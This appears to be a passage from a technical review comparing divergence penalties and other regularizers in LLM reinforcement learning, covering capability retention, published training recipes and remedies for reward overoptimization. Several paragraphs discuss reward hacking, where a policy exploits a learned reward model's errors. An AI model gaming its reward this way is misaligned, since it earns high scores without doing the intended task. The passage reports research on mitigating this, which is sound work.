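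*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the fairest comparison. It varies the weight of every penalty, averages over five runs, and compares the range of correct answers at similar accuracy. Its proposed penalty, CoKL, specifically targets the reference model's mix of correct answers. Entropy bonuses, both directions of KL, and Jensen–Shannon all either lost accuracy or moved further from that mix than CoKL did. The evaluation partly favors CoKL, since one of the measures is the divergence between the trained and reference policies' correct answers. But CoKL also covered more of the distinct kinds of correct answer in 64 attempts. The choice of which responses to penalize may therefore matter more than the choice of the divergence's generator.

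### Current practice

Published recipes use either a reverse KL penalty or no divergence penalty, and none of those mentioned here uses chi-squared. Laidlaw and colleagues call the KL penalty the industry standard for RLHF. OpenAI's InstructGPT combined it with further training on ordinary text to preserve the model's general abilities, and DeepSeek's original version of GRPO penalized KL divergence from a fixed reference model. DAPO, which ByteDance and Tsinghua University released in 2025, dropped the penalty, and many recipes for reasoning models have since done the same. Companies seldom disclose the penalties used to train their latest models, so what the leading laboratories use in 2026 is largely unknown.

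*Learning When to Think* (2026) gives the usual reason for setting $\beta$ to zero, which is that a penalty that stabilizes ordinary RLHF can prevent a model from finding new ways to reason. The model in that work had to learn to answer quickly or stop thinking early, which its starting version rarely did, so penalizing departures from that version would have worked against the goal. This argument is much stronger when a program checks the answers than when a learned reward model scores them. A proof can be strange and still correct, but a learned reward model may well be wrong when it gives a strange response a high score.

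Training without a reference penalty can still limit the policy in other ways. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that when rewards came only at the end of a task, GRPO collapsed without its KL term, and errors increased as training went on. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty measured distance from the policy that had generated the latest batch. Yao and colleagues studied the same kind of limit and report that DRPO made training more stable and efficient across several model sizes and architectures. In their ablations, KL and total variation penalties could do worse because their gradients still depended on probability ratios. Neither result shows whether a penalty on distance from the original model is needed.

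Several remedies for overoptimization don't change the divergence, yet compare well with those that do. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalizes large gradients during training. In both RLHF and mathematics, this worked better than either keeping or removing the KL penalty. Results for ensembles are mixed. The ensemble method PEPO beat χPO, but in Liu and colleagues' RLHF test, an ensemble of reward models improved only slightly on the reference policy and had a lower worst-case return than their chi-squared-based method.

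A better reward model can matter more than all of these choices. In the sampling-time experiments on MATH, the choice of reward model affected accuracy far more than the choice between chi-squared regularization and best-of-n. New comparisons of the policy's own responses should also help, because they correct the reward for the kinds of responses it now produces. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback reduces overoptimization and present χPO as an option for developers who cannot afford it. None of these experiments measures how many new comparisons would give the same benefit as changing the divergence.
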